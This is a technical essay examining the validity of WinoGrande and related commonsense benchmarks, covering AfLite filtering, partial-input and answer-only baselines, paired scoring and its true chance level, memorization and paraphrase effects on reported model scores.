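The first version of the WinoGrande paper, also from 2019, describes an earlier release of the dataset. For that release, AfLite used embeddings from BERT instead of RoBERTa and kept 25,680 items, of which 4,279 formed the test set. The best full model, a BERT fine-tuned first on Rahman and Ng's pronoun questions and then on WinoGrande, scored 61.6%.

For the local baseline, Sakaguchi and colleagues trained BERT twice on only a few words around the blank, once with about 25,000 items that AfLite had kept and once with 25,000 items drawn at random. The first run scored 55.4% and the second 54.1%. They describe both scores as close to chance, but on 4,279 items the standard error is under 0.8 points, so the scores are about seven and five standard errors above 50%. The full model was 11.6 points above chance and the better local model was 5.4 points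 above it, so a few words around the blank were enough for nearly half of BERT's gain over guessing on that release. Readers would not suspect this from the paper's conclusion that the local context alone is not enough.

WinoGrande also draws a doubtful conclusion from the two runs. Because the scores hardly differ, it infers that the human checkers had already removed the word associations and left none for AfLite to remove. But the two runs differ only in their training items, and both used the filtered test set. If AfLite had deleted many associative items from the test set, neither model could have gained from them, and the results could have looked the same. To separate the effects of the checkers and the algorithm, one would have to test a local model on items that AfLite had not yet filtered. Neither version of the paper reports such a score.

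The local scores are lower in the final version, but the published figures can't show which of several changes between the two releases lowered them. A smaller share of the questions passed the human checks (68%, compared with 90%), AfLite used a stronger model and kept fewer than half as many items, and the final BERT had no prior training on Rahman and Ng's questions, some of which are associative themselves.

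### Measuring after the filter

Le Bras and colleagues' results on SNLI show how much it matters whether a partial-input baseline is measured before or after filtering. A hypothesis-only RoBERTa scored 72.0% when trained on the original data. Trained on a random 92,000 pairs, it scored 70.4%, so the smaller training set made little difference. On the 92,000 pairs that AfLite kept, it scored 48.5%. AfLite removed more than half of the baseline's advantage over random guessing, even though it used embeddings of the whole premise and hypothesis pair and did not target cues in the hypotheses specifically.

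WinoGrande's local score describes only the 12,282 items that survived filtering. We can infer little from it about how well the 77,000 questions from crowdworkers, or the 53,000 that passed the human checks, would resist a local model. Similarly, nobody could tell from the filtered SNLI's hypothesis-only score of 48.5% alone that the crowdworkers' original sentences gave away so much. This matters to anyone who wants to copy the procedure without the filter, or who trains models on the 31,000 items that AfLite deleted and Sakaguchi and colleagues released as extra training data.

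The comparison also offers WinoGrande some support. The hypothesis-only model still scored 15 points above guessing on filtered SNLI, while the local models scored barely above guessing on filtered WinoGrande. If the local cues in WinoGrande had been as strong as the hypothesis cues in SNLI, some trace of them would probably have survived filtering. More likely, the local cues left by the checkers were already fairly weak, and AfLite reduced them further.

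Filtering can also make a benchmark harder for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied a version of AfLite to the evaluation data of four datasets, two for inference and two for commonsense questions, using embeddings from each of 18 models in turn. When they filtered MultiNLI with the strongest model, no model scored above 45% on the remaining examples, although most score 80% to 90% on the full set. Models' accuracy fell most on sets filtered using their own pretrained base, and nearly all of them ranked several places lower on those sets.

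WinoGrande was not among the four datasets, but its final version has the feature that Phang and colleagues warn about, because RoBERTa both supplied the embeddings for filtering and was one of the models tested. RoBERTa did slightly worse than BERT on local context windows, which is consistent with that effect, but a gap of 1.9 points on 1,767 items could well be chance. On whole sentences, RoBERTa did far better than BERT despite the filter.

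Phang and colleagues also found that AfLite with stronger models keeps more items on which human annotators disagree. For SNLI, Le Bras and colleagues estimate that human accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8% after filtering. WinoGrande seems to have been less affected, because people still scored 94% on the filtered questions. That score is partly due to earlier checks, since every question had already passed a test in which most of three workers chose the intended answer. The 94% is also the accuracy of the majority answer of three workers.

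### Full models at chance

Training data also makes the near-chance scores harder to interpret. RoBERTa scored 79.1% after training on about 40,000 items, including the 31,000 that AfLite had removed. Sakaguchi and colleagues report in a footnote that BERT and RoBERTa reached only chance level when trained on just the 9,248 items that remained after filtering, even though they received whole sentences.

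A small training set doesn't explain the failure. In WinoGrande's training-size experiments, RoBERTa scored 59% after training on 800 items drawn at random from the full collection. It scored lower after training on more than eleven times as many filtered items. AfLite's design suggests why. In every round, it trains classifiers on 10,000 items, tests them on the rest, and deletes the ones they get right. Training a model on 9,248 surviving items and testing it on other surviving items nearly repeats that experiment, without the test items on which the model would have succeeded. Full fine-tuning is more powerful than a linear classifier with fixed embeddings, but evidently not by enough to succeed on the items that remain.

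A chance-level score after training on the filtered data therefore doesn't show whether a model lacked the necessary words. The description of the baseline does not specify whether the local models trained on the 9,248 filtered items or the full 40,000. If they trained on the filtered items, their scores of 50% and 52% are not evidence about whether the window contains the answer. If they trained on the full set, the comparison with 64.9% and 79.1% is fair, and the low scores are good evidence that the window contains little useful information. In the first version, the local model trained on 25,000 random items and did learn something.

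AfLite had rejected more than three quarters of the 40,000 training items as too predictable, yet training on the full set raised RoBERTa from chance to 79% on test items that had passed the filter. Either the rejected items teach something about the task, or the patterns that AfLite was meant to remove still exist in the test set in a weaker form, or both. Sakaguchi and colleagues are cautious about the similar gains that their models made on older pronoun datasets, and they leave open how much of the improvement comes from common sense and how much from better use of biases.

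### Patterns that need both clauses

Sakaguchi and colleagues give examples of sentence pairs that AfLite flagged. In one pair, William can climb only beginner walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, because ___ is "very weak" in one sentence and "very strong" in its twin. In another, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks, because he finds them "exciting" in one sentence and "dull" in the other.

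A program can solve these without knowing anything about climbing or monkeys, by labeling each description as positive or negative and choosing the candidate whose label matches the end of the sentence. "Only beginner walls" and "weak" both sound negative, so the answer is William. "Advanced" and "strong" both sound positive, so the answer to the twin is Jason. Sakaguchi and colleagues call this a polarity pattern and stress that it concerns the structure of the sentence, unlike the telltale words in inference datasets. Filtering by word statistics missed it because no single word indicates the answer.

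Twin sentences don't help here, because they cancel only cues that don't depend on the special word. Replacing "weak" with "strong" changes both the sentiment and the right answer, so the rule gives the correct answer for both twins.

The local baseline cannot detect the polarity pattern either. From the climbing item, the local model receives only "ones because", a name, and "was very weak". The end of the sentence is negative, but the window does not show which climber had the negative description. Even if every item in the collection followed the pattern, the local model would still score 50%. The pattern is a counterpart of Feng and colleagues' code words that the writers produced unintentionally, and finding it required a method that looked at whole items.

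The sentiment rule is less clearly an objectionable shortcut than Sakaguchi and colleagues suggest. Weak climbers do keep to easier walls, so a person who knows this will give the same answers as the rule. The rule fails elsewhere, for instance on the card game question. Losing and being accused of cheating are both negative, so the rule would pick Katrina as the one who kept losing, when in fact Sarah kept losing and therefore accused Katrina. A test with too many items like the climbing one would reward a program that only matches sentiment, so there is good reason to remove some of them. But this also removes plain, well-formed questions about why people do what they do. The published examples don't show how common the pattern was, or how much of it remained after the deletions.

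Kocijan and colleagues found that the filtered dataset still contains cues that link the two parts of an item. One item reads "The doctor diagnosed Justin with bipolar and Robert with anxiety," and then says that one of them had terrible nerves recently. Google results link nerves with anxiety more strongly than with bipolar disorder, and that association is enough to choose Robert. The local window would begin at the end of the first sentence, so it might include "with anxiety", but those words would come before whichever name was being tested and favor neither. In another item, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because either the tables or the tablecloths were square. A program could copy the answer from the first half of the sentence, but a local model would have no basis for choosing between square tables and square tablecloths.

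These are individual items that the critics selected, so they don't establish how many others there are. They do show that the validation rule and the local baseline miss the same flaw. Both test only whether the words near the blank reveal the answer, not whether one of those words matches a word in the earlier clause. The racecar example had the same flaw, but with the two words closer together.

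AfLite also made the dataset's twins less effective as a protection against bias. It scores each question separately, so it often deletes one twin and keeps the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that about a third of the filtered questions had no twin, while Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. The higher figure looks right, because Elazar, Zhang and colleagues could pair only 568 of the 1,267 development questions, leaving 55% unpaired. A cue that ignores the special word cannot beat chance on complete pairs, because it is right for only one twin in each, but it can beat chance on unpaired questions. If AfLite tended to delete the twin for which such a cue was right, the cue would point systematically to the wrong answer in the surviving twins, and a model could learn that too.

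A second partial-input baseline, which hides only the special word, could detect cues that WinoGrande's filter left behind or created, and it would take little compute. It can score at most 50% on complete pairs, so any higher score on the unpaired items would be a sign of such cues. The local-context-only baseline can't detect them this way because its window usually contains the special word and leaves out most of the rest of the sentence.

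## Truncated sentences and paired scoring, 2021 to 2025

WinoGrande's local-context-only baseline covers one dataset and one way of cutting a sentence. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar and colleagues cut sentences in two other ways, applied both methods to the original Winograd schemas and WinoGrande, and changed how twin sentences are scored.

The pronoun-clause control keeps only the part of the sentence that contains the pronoun. A program splits the text at punctuation and at words such as "because", "but" and "so", which reduces the trophy sentence to "because it is too large". Trichelair and colleagues had earlier asked annotators to judge much the same fragment. The no-candidates control deletes only the two candidates, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". In both controls, the model still receives the trophy and the suitcase as answer options and scores the shortened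 text with each.

Elazar and colleagues call the damaged sentences nonsensical and expect people to fail on them, so they treat any score above chance as a sign of artifacts. That is reasonable for the pronoun clause but less so for the no-candidates control, because common sense can sometimes restore what that control deleted. A reader choosing between a trophy and a suitcase knows that the suitcase is the container, so the trophy must be what doesn't fit and is therefore too large. A good score may then come from the knowledge that the test is meant to measure.

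### Whole sentences in training, fragments in testing

Sakaguchi and colleagues trained and tested their baseline on sentence fragments. Elazar and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on whole WinoGrande sentences and removed parts of only the test sentences, so scores from the two baselines can mean different things.

A model trained on fragments learns whatever in them predicts the label, including writers' habits that nobody thought to look for. This makes it better for detecting dataset-specific bias, but it needs thousands of training items of the same kind, and the original collection has only 273. If a model trained on whole sentences answers correctly from a fragment, it is using something it learned from ordinary text in pretraining or from WinoGrande. On the original schemas, a correct answer from such a model therefore points to language-based bias or memorized sentences, not to the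 habits of the people who wrote those schemas.

The price is that a low score means little, since the model may fail simply because damaged sentences are unlike anything it trained on.

Elazar and colleagues scored each control by ordinary accuracy (single scoring) and by paired scoring, which gives credit only if the model answers both twins correctly. They call the paired method group scoring and define it more generally as giving a group of similar items the score of its lowest-scoring item. Abdou and colleagues had already scored Winograd pairs this way.

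| Accuracy of RoBERTa (%) | Original schemas | Original schemas without associative items | WinoGrande development set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence, single | 89.71 | 89.45 | 71.49 |
| Whole sentence, paired | 79.41 | 79.09 | 58.45 |
| Pronoun clause, single | 64.88 | 59.90 | 53.11 |
| Pronoun clause, paired | 33.88 | 25.00 | 22.34 |
| No candidates, single | 60.72 | 58.06 | 53.07 |
| No candidates, paired | 40.35 | 34.41 | 31.05 |

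Elazar and colleagues take 25% as chance for paired scoring. They conclude that the original schemas contain many artifacts, that some remain after the associative items are removed, and that WinoGrande has far fewer, presumably because of AfLite filtering.

The WinoGrande column covers only the 568 development items that still have their twin. The same model scored 78.3% on all 1,267 items, so it must have scored about 84% on the 699 items without a twin, 12 points higher than on the paired items. Elazar and colleagues suspect that the unpaired items contain artifacts, which fits the concern that AfLite weakened the twins' protection against artifacts by separating them. But AfLite deletes items that are easy for its classifiers, so the remaining pairs may simply be harder, since both items in each pair passed that filter.

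### The chance level of a paired score

The 25% figure comes from multiplying one half by one half, which assumes that a guessing model answers the twins independently. Twins are nearly identical, so a model's answers to them are seldom independent.

Let *g* be the share of pairs in which the model gets both twins right, *b* the share in which it gets both wrong, and *s* the share in which it gets one right. Each pair in *g* contributes two correct answers and each pair in *s* contributes one, so single accuracy is *g* + *s*/2. Since *s* = 1 − *g* − *b*, this becomes

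$$A = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(g - b)$$

A model with no useful information has a single accuracy of one half, so *g* equals *b*, but the formula doesn't fix their size. A model that ignores the special word picks the same candidate for both twins, gets exactly one right in every pair, and has a paired score of 0%. A model that always changes its answer between the twins, but in a random direction, gets both right in half of the pairs and scores 50%. The chance level of a paired score is therefore half the rate at which the model changes its answer, and can be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

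Elazar and colleagues' own training curves seem to contain a case of this. After fine-tuning on 8,000 WinoGrande items, RoBERTa averaged 50.35% on single items and 39.32% on pairs. If both averages cover the same items, it got about 39% of the pairs entirely right and 39% entirely wrong. Its paired score was 14 points above the 25% expected from independent random guesses, although it had learned nothing that helped it answer single items.

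Single accuracy over complete pairs does not have this problem. Kocijan and colleagues explain that the designers of the original challenge meant to draw one sentence at random from each pair, in which case a guesser's expected score stays at exactly 50%.

### Recovering the counts

The formula can also be rearranged to give *b* from the single and paired scores, as *b* = *g* + 1 − 2*A*. For the pronoun clause on the original schemas, this gives 0.3388 + 1 − 1.2976 = 0.041. Elazar and colleagues publish only percentages, so the counts in the next table are reconstructed as the whole numbers that reproduce both published scores.

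| Control and test set | Pairs | Both right | Both wrong | One right | Chance level (%) | Paired score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun clause, original schemas | 121 | 41 | 5 | 75 | 19.0 | 33.88 |
| Pronoun clause, without associative items | 96 | 24 | 5 | 67 | 15.1 | 25.00 |
| Pronoun clause, WinoGrande | 273 | 61 | 44 | 168 | 19.2 | 22.34 |
| No candidates, without associative items | 93 | 32 | 17 | 44 | 26.3 | 34.41 |
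| No candidates, WinoGrande | 277 | 86 | 69 | 122 | 28.0 | 31.05 |

The scores in the first row are consistent with 121 pairs. Getting both sentences right in 41 pairs and one right in 75 gives 157 correct answers out of 242, or 64.88%, and 41 of 121 pairs is 33.88%. The numbers of pairs are a little below the 136 and 284 that Elazar and colleagues report for whole sentences, presumably because their program couldn't cut every sentence. The no-candidates scores on the full original collection, 60.72% and 40.35%, don't match any whole number of pairs, so one of them may be a misprint.

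The counts matter most for the schemas without associative items, where RoBERTa's paired score of 25.00% looks like pure guessing but the model got 24 pairs entirely right and only 5 entirely wrong. If the clause held no information, each of those 29 pairs would be equally likely to be entirely right or entirely wrong, and a split this uneven would occur about once in 1,800 tries. So RoBERTa could use something in the final clauses of schemas that three annotators had not agreed to call associative. Kocijan and colleagues write that Elazar and colleagues' automated measure largely replicated the annotators' choices, but the counts only partly support this. The 25 pairs removed with the associative items include 17 that the model got entirely right and none that it got entirely wrong, so the annotators found the easiest ones. However, the schemas they left in account for 19 of the 36 pairs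 in the overall surplus of entirely right pairs over entirely wrong ones.

On WinoGrande, the two controls have paired scores of 22.34% and 31.05%, and Elazar and colleagues count only the second as above random. But in both cases the pairs entirely right outnumber the pairs entirely wrong by 17. The second score is higher because the model changed its answer more often when the candidates were missing, in 56% of the pairs compared with 38%. The first score comes from 61 pairs entirely right against 44 entirely wrong, a split that would arise by luck about one time in eight.

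If a model can solve some pairs and guesses on the rest, *g* − *b* estimates the share it can solve. For the pronoun clause, the estimate is 30% for the original schemas, 20% for those without associative items and 6% for WinoGrande. The ranking that Elazar and colleagues drew from the paired scores still holds. The WinoGrande figure also agrees with the earlier estimate from Sakaguchi and colleagues' baseline that local context solves at most about one item in twelve.

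An appendix to the study repeats the experiment with a different training objective, in which RoBERTa scores the candidates with the output layer it used to fill in missing words during pretraining. The paired scores for the pronoun clause fall to 16.67% on the schemas without associative items and 14.18% on WinoGrande, which Elazar and colleagues interpret as random. The reconstructed counts are 16 pairs with both sentences right and 3 with both wrong on the schemas, and 40 and 15 on WinoGrande. The WinoGrande split would occur by chance about once in a thousand tries. The dataset therefore does seem to have a weak local cue, which this version of the model used in about 9% of pairs.

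### A claim that models perform at random

The same mistake affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that language models without fine-tuning "perform randomly" on Winograd sentences. Elazar and colleagues tested this by replacing the pronoun with the right candidate, hiding the special word, and having each model choose between the two special words. After "because the trophy is too", for instance, the model chooses between "large" and "small". This avoids comparing candidates that language models split into different numbers of pieces.

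Six models scored between 52.8% and 58.7% on single WinoGrande items and between 7.6% and 20.8% on pairs. All the paired scores are below 25%, hence the conclusion. The best model, ALBERT-xxlarge, scored 58.68% and 20.83%, which corresponds to 30 pairs entirely right and 5 entirely wrong out of 144. The other five models also got more pairs entirely right than entirely wrong. (The paper mentions 354 converted sentences, which would make 177 pairs, but its percentages fit 144.)

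The paired scores are probably low because a model tends to prefer the same special word in both twins, perhaps the more common one, and so gets one twin right and the other wrong. This performance is weak but not random, and it leaves open whether common sense or word association produced the surplus.

Elazar and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning teaches models facts they should already know before taking a commonsense test. In one original schema, a large ball crashes through a table because "it" was made of steel, or of styrofoam in the paired version. A WinoGrande training item compares a steel property with a wooden one and says which was harder. A model may learn from it that steel is hard and then solve the steel version of the schema without learning anything about styrofoam. They recommend using WinoGrande for testing but not for training. Their argument doesn't depend on the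 25% figure, but it also applies to their own controls, which used a model fine-tuned on WinoGrande.

### The memorized trophy

RoBERTa answered both twins of the trophy schema correctly under both controls, including when it saw only "because it is too large". The annotators had rightly not marked the schema as associative.

Elazar and colleagues suspect that the sentence was in the model's training data. It is the standard example in articles about machine understanding, and they easily found it on several websites. Two of the three sites they list appear in the February 2019 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that was reportedly part of RoBERTa's training data. They can't confirm their suspicion because nobody published the exact training text.

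If they are right, the fragment worked because the model had memorized the sentence. The words "because it is too large" carry no general association or writer's habit, but together with "trophy" and "suitcase" they may be enough to identify a famous sentence, and a model trained on that sentence and a discussion of its answer can answer without seeing the rest. A partial-input score doesn't show which of these explanations is correct. Memorization also depends on the model's training text, so the same schema could pass the test with one model and fail it with the next.

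The original collection is badly exposed to this. According to counts cited in *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025), about 30% of the original sentences appear in The Pile and 58.2% in RedPajama, two large public training collections. A sentence can appear without its answer, and Radford and colleagues found only one schema whose answer GPT-2's training text revealed. But the original schemas have been online and discussed since 2011. WinoGrande's test items are better protected, because its makers never published the labels.

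### WinoGrande scores since 2021

UNICORN, a system fine-tuned on WinoGrande and other commonsense datasets, soon surpassed RoBERTa's 79.1%. Kocijan and colleagues report that it had reached about 91% by 2021. More recent scores come mostly from general-purpose models given a few examples in the prompt or none.

In *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*, Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues (2025) tested twelve models on the English test set, giving each model three examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94.7%, slightly above the human figure of 94%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.6%, GPT-4.1 85.4%, Llama 3.1-405B 84.3% and GPT-5 83.5%. The smallest Llama tested, with 8 billion parameters, scored 55.5%. These scores don't rank the models fairly, because Claude ran in its default thinking mode, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a minimal reasoning budget and GPT-5 with no reasoning.

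Models that have only been pretrained score lower. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives scores without any examples of 78.9% for the previous base model, 79.5% for the smaller new one and 81.5% for the larger new one, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The best is only 2.4 points above the 2019 RoBERTa, although RoBERTa, unlike these models, had about 40,000 practice items.

Flaws in the test account for part of the remaining gap. While translating it into Estonian, Ojastu and colleagues found that 89 of the 1,767 test items were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Four large open models averaged 56.5% on these items and 81.3% on most of the others. A model that answered every sound item correctly and guessed on the 89 would score about 97.5%. Claude's score of 94.7% means about 94 errors, and if it did no better than chance on the flawed items, they would account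 for nearly half of its errors.

Translation can also easily introduce a new local cue. In one English item, a girl eats less beans than meat because ___ made her full. The machine translation used a singular Estonian verb, which agrees with "meat" but not with the plural "beans", so grammar alone gives the answer. The human translators rephrased the sentence to remove the cue. A local-context-only baseline should detect a cue like this, since the verb is next to the blank.

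None of these new scores is reported with a partial-input control or a paired score. According to the thesis *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), accuracy over all single items is still the most common way of scoring WinoGrande. Paired scoring would have to leave out most of the benchmark, since more than half of the filtered items have no twin.

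### Moving the blank to the end

WinoWhat, by Gevers and colleagues, tests WinoGrande scores by paraphrasing the development set so that the blank comes last. A sentence ending "The ___ was closer", for example, becomes one ending "so the closer choice was the ___". Five language models proposed rewordings, and the researchers picked the best one for each item or, in 433 cases, corrected it by hand. They dropped 82 items, about 6% of the set, because they broke the rules for Winograd schemas. Ojastu and colleagues found flaws in 5% of the test items.

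All ten models in the main comparison, from the Gemma 2, LLaMA 2 and OPT families, scored 6 to 12 points lower on the paraphrases. LLaMA 2 70B, the best of them, fell from 78% to 70%. Gevers and colleagues conclude that earlier scores overestimated the models' reasoning, and suggest that the models rely on dataset artifacts, memorization or both.

They then tested the second possibility, that the models had memorized the items. They found no exact copies of the development items in The Pile, the training text of the Pythia models. Yet the largest Pythia model scored 63% on the original items and 52% on the paraphrases, and this gap grew with model size, from 1 point to 11. RedPajama, which they used as a stand-in for LLaMA 1's training text, contains 22 of the items, each copied once from an academic paper. LLaMA 1 did not do significantly better on those 22 than on the rest, although a sizable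 effect could go undetected with so few items. The search would also have missed reworded copies, but the Pythia result is still hard to explain by memorization.

As a further check they paraphrased 100 items from WinoGrande's test set, which they had to label themselves, and 100 of the original schemas. Averaged over the ten models, the accuracies are:

| Items | Original wording (%) | Paraphrase (%) |
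|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande development set | 68.7 | 59.4 |
| WinoGrande test set, 100 items | 67.9 | 58.5 |
| Original Winograd schemas, 100 items | 81.9 | 58.0 |

Rewording lowers scores by 9 points on both WinoGrande sets. Only the development set has public labels, so leaked answers do not explain the drop. Scores on the original schemas fall by 24 points, which eliminates their entire advantage over WinoGrande. This would be expected if many of those sentences were in the models' training data, but with only 100 items, chance may also have contributed.

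For WinoGrande, the scoring is a more likely cause than the paraphrase. With the original wording, Gevers and colleagues used Trinh and Le's partial scoring, which leaves out the candidate's own probability. The paraphrase moves the blank to the end, which leaves no later words to score, so they compared the candidates' own probabilities instead. A candidate can then score higher just because it is the more common word. They think the new measure is more transparent but acknowledge that they can't separate its effect from that of the rewording, and they plan a version that paraphrases without moving the blank.

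Their own results show how much scores can depend on the way a benchmark is run. In their test, Gemma 2 27B scored 66% on the original items, below the 74% of Gemma 2 9B and nearly 18 points below the 83.7% Google had reported for the 27B model. The gap from Google's figure is larger than any model's drop on the paraphrased development set.

The artifact explanation has another weakness. The prompt that Gevers and colleagues used forbids any change of meaning, and its examples keep most of the original words, so a cue that links "anxiety" with "nerves", or "advanced" with "strong", should survive the rewording largely intact. If models were solving WinoGrande through such cues, the paraphrases should have lowered their performance less than they did.

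## Answer-only scores on commonsense benchmarks, 2021 onward

Gevers and colleagues scored WinoGrande by comparing the probabilities that language models gave to each candidate or to the words after it. The same method gives a partial-input baseline that needs no training items if the researcher deletes the question and has the model score each answer option on its own. Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, ran this answer-only baseline on four commonsense benchmarks. They used Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, and five smaller models trained on the same data.

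### Scoring an option without its question

A language model gives each token (a word or a piece of a word) a probability that depends on the tokens before it. Write *x* for the question and *y* for an answer option with |*y*| tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues score the option by its average log probability per token and choose the option with the highest score:

$$s(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

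Without the division by |*y*|, short options would have an advantage, because every extra token lowers the total. For example, an option with two tokens at a log probability of −2 each totals −4, while one with eight tokens at −1.5 each totals −12. The short option has the higher total, but the long one has the higher average, −1.5 compared with −2.

The answer-only baseline uses *s*(*y*) instead of *s*(*y* | *x*), so the model receives the same options without the preceding context. One HellaSwag question begins with a woman and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. In the full test, the model estimates the probability of the ending "gets the dog wet, then it runs away again" given that beginning, while in the answer-only test it estimates the probability of the ending alone.

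WinoGrande has no separate question, so Hoffmann and colleagues score each sentence from the candidate onward. For the trophy sentence, the answer-only model compares "trophy is too large" with "suitcase is too large". This is a local-context-only baseline whose window starts two words later than that of Sakaguchi and colleagues. In their example item, a map and a GPS helped the speaker get home, and the speaker got lost when one of them "got turned off". Because a paper map can't be turned off, the fragment alone is enough to choose the GPS, which is the kind of flaw that such a baseline is meant to detect.

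Unlike the BERT that Sakaguchi and colleagues trained on fragments, Gopher can only pick the option it rates more probable as text. Its answer-only score therefore measures associations from pretraining, and a writer's habit affects it only if the habit makes the wrong options less probable. The score also includes the probability of the candidate itself, as in Trinh and Le's full scoring, so a bias toward the more common word can hide a weak association with the words that follow. A chance-level score from this baseline is thus weaker evidence against local cues than one from a well-trained local model.

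### Four benchmarks

Hoffmann and colleagues chose benchmarks that cover different kinds of common sense. Each HellaSwag item has a short description and four possible endings. Social IQa has three-option questions about people's motives and feelings. PIQA items give two ways to reach a practical goal, such as finding something lost on a carpet. All scores come from the public validation sets, without examples in the prompt. The last two columns show the scores corrected for guessing.

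| Benchmark | Random guessing (%) | Answer only (%) | With question (%) | Answer only, corrected (%) | With question, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25.0 | 57.0 | 79.1 | 42.7 | 72.1 |
| PIQA | 50.0 | 73.2 | 80.5 | 46.4 | 61.0 |
| Social IQa | 33.3 | 36.3 | 50.2 | 4.5 | 25.3 |
| WinoGrande | 50.0 | 50.8 | 71.1 | 1.6 | 42.2 |

The correction assumes that a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the items and guesses blindly among the *m* options on the rest. Its accuracy is then *a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*, which gives

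$$k = \frac{a - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}$$

For PIQA, *k* is (0.732 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 46% of the items, without the goal and 61% with it. Teachers have long marked exams in an equivalent way. With two options, *k* is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, a rule that *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of scoring methods, traces back to 1920. With *m* options, the marker deducts 1/(*m* − 1) of a point for each wrong answer, as *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification* explains. For HellaSwag without the question, that gives 57.0 − 43.0/3, or 42.7 again. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand works of art, uses the same formula because its questions have different numbers of options.

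By this measure, Gopher can answer more than two fifths of HellaSwag and PIQA without reading the question. Its answer-only score on PIQA beats those of two 2018 models that were given the goal and trained on 16,000 PIQA items. *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the dataset, reports 70.9% for GPT and 67.1% for BERT on the same validation set.

Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that scores on WinoGrande and Social IQa, where the answer-only model did about as well as random guessing, are more reliable estimates of common sense. For WinoGrande, this fits the evidence from trained local models. Social IQa may have a weak cue, but it would help with fewer than one item in twenty. Without the question, all six models scored between 35.5% and 36.9%, and Gopher's 36.3% is almost three standard errors above the 33.3% expected from guessing.

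### What blind guessing leaves out

According to *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, the main criticism of the correction is that it assumes people either know an answer completely or guess blindly. Students often have partial knowledge. A language model that compares probabilities never guesses blindly, and its preference can favor the wrong option as easily as the right one.

*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) removed the questions from HellaSwag and had ten models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters score the endings by average log probability. All ten models chose the right ending on 18% of the questions. On 25%, all ten scored a wrong ending above the right one. If the models had been guessing independently among the four endings, all ten would have been wrong on only about 6% of the questions (0.75¹⁰).

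Misleading cues affect the corrected scores. If the endings mislead Gopher on 20% of HellaSwag's questions, point to the right answer on a share *f*, and leave it to guess on the rest, then 0.57 = *f* + (0.8 − *f*)/4, so *f* is 49%, whereas the corrected score is 43%. The corrected score is better read as the share of questions with a helpful cue minus part of the share with a misleading one.

### Why subtracting the scores miscounts

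The difference between the full score and the answer-only score does not measure the share of items that need the question. For PIQA, this difference is 7.3 percentage points with the raw scores and 14.6 with the corrected ones.

The difference between a model's scores with and without the questions depends on how well the model can use the questions, as well as on whether the items require them. On 100 two-option items with no cues to the answer in the options, a model that understands every question scores 100 with the questions and about 50 without them. The difference is about 50, although all 100 items require the question. Correcting for guessing raises it to about 100, but a model that understands only 60 of the questions would get a corrected difference of about 60 on the same items.

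Subtraction also hides items on which the question misleads the model. Gopher's two PIQA scores are compatible with 7.3% of the items being right only with the goal and none being right only without it. They are equally compatible with 26.8% being right only with the goal and 19.5% only without it. Finding out which is true requires comparing the two answers to each item. Chizhov and colleagues did this for HellaSwag (the rows may not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding):

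| Model (share of questions, %) | Right both ways | Right only with question | Right only without | Wrong both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PleIAs 1B | 28 | 13 | 6 | 52 |
| Pythia 1B | 32 | 14 | 5 | 49 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43 | 19 | 4 | 33 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 60 | 24 | 2 | 15 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 64 | 23 | 1 | 11 |

Subtracting the answer-only score from the full-question score gives roughly the share of items that the two 32-billion-parameter models answered correctly only with the question. For PleIAs, it gives 7%, while the actual share is 13%. Even the actual share underestimates how many items need the question, because some items answered correctly both ways were lucky guesses without it, and the models may have missed other items because they could not use the context.

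Chizhov and colleagues found that, averaged over all their tests, 68% of predictions stayed the same without the question, and they infer that the question plays no decisive role in about 68% of cases. But an unchanged answer can be wrong both times. PleIAs gave the same wrong ending with and without the context on 41% of all questions, and the same right ending on 28%. A weak model that can't follow the description will keep its answer whatever the description is, so its unchanged answers are little evidence about the question's role. Nor does an unchanged right answer prove that the model ignored the context, for the same reason that a high hypothesis-only score doesn't prove that a model ignores the premise.

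### Larger models need the question less

The scores also depend on the size of the model. Hoffmann and colleagues report these results for their six models:

| Parameters | HellaSwag, answer only (%) | HellaSwag, with question (%) | PIQA, answer only (%) | PIQA, with goal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 25.8 | 28.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 |
| 117 million | 29.2 | 33.5 | 62.1 | 65.5 |
| 417 million | 35.6 | 44.1 | 65.9 | 70.9 |
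| 1.4 billion | 43.2 | 56.7 | 68.4 | 74.4 |
| 7.1 billion | 50.4 | 69.5 | 70.0 | 77.4 |
| 280 billion | 57.0 | 79.1 | 73.2 | 80.5 |

On HellaSwag, the smallest model's answer-only score was 25.8%, almost exactly chance. Larger models scored above chance on the same endings, so the endings must contain cues that the smallest model did not exploit. A chance-level score is therefore evidence only about the model tested. On WinoGrande, answer-only scores stayed between 48.5% and 52.4% at every model size, which is better evidence that cues are absent than a single model's score would be, although a more capable model could still score above chance.

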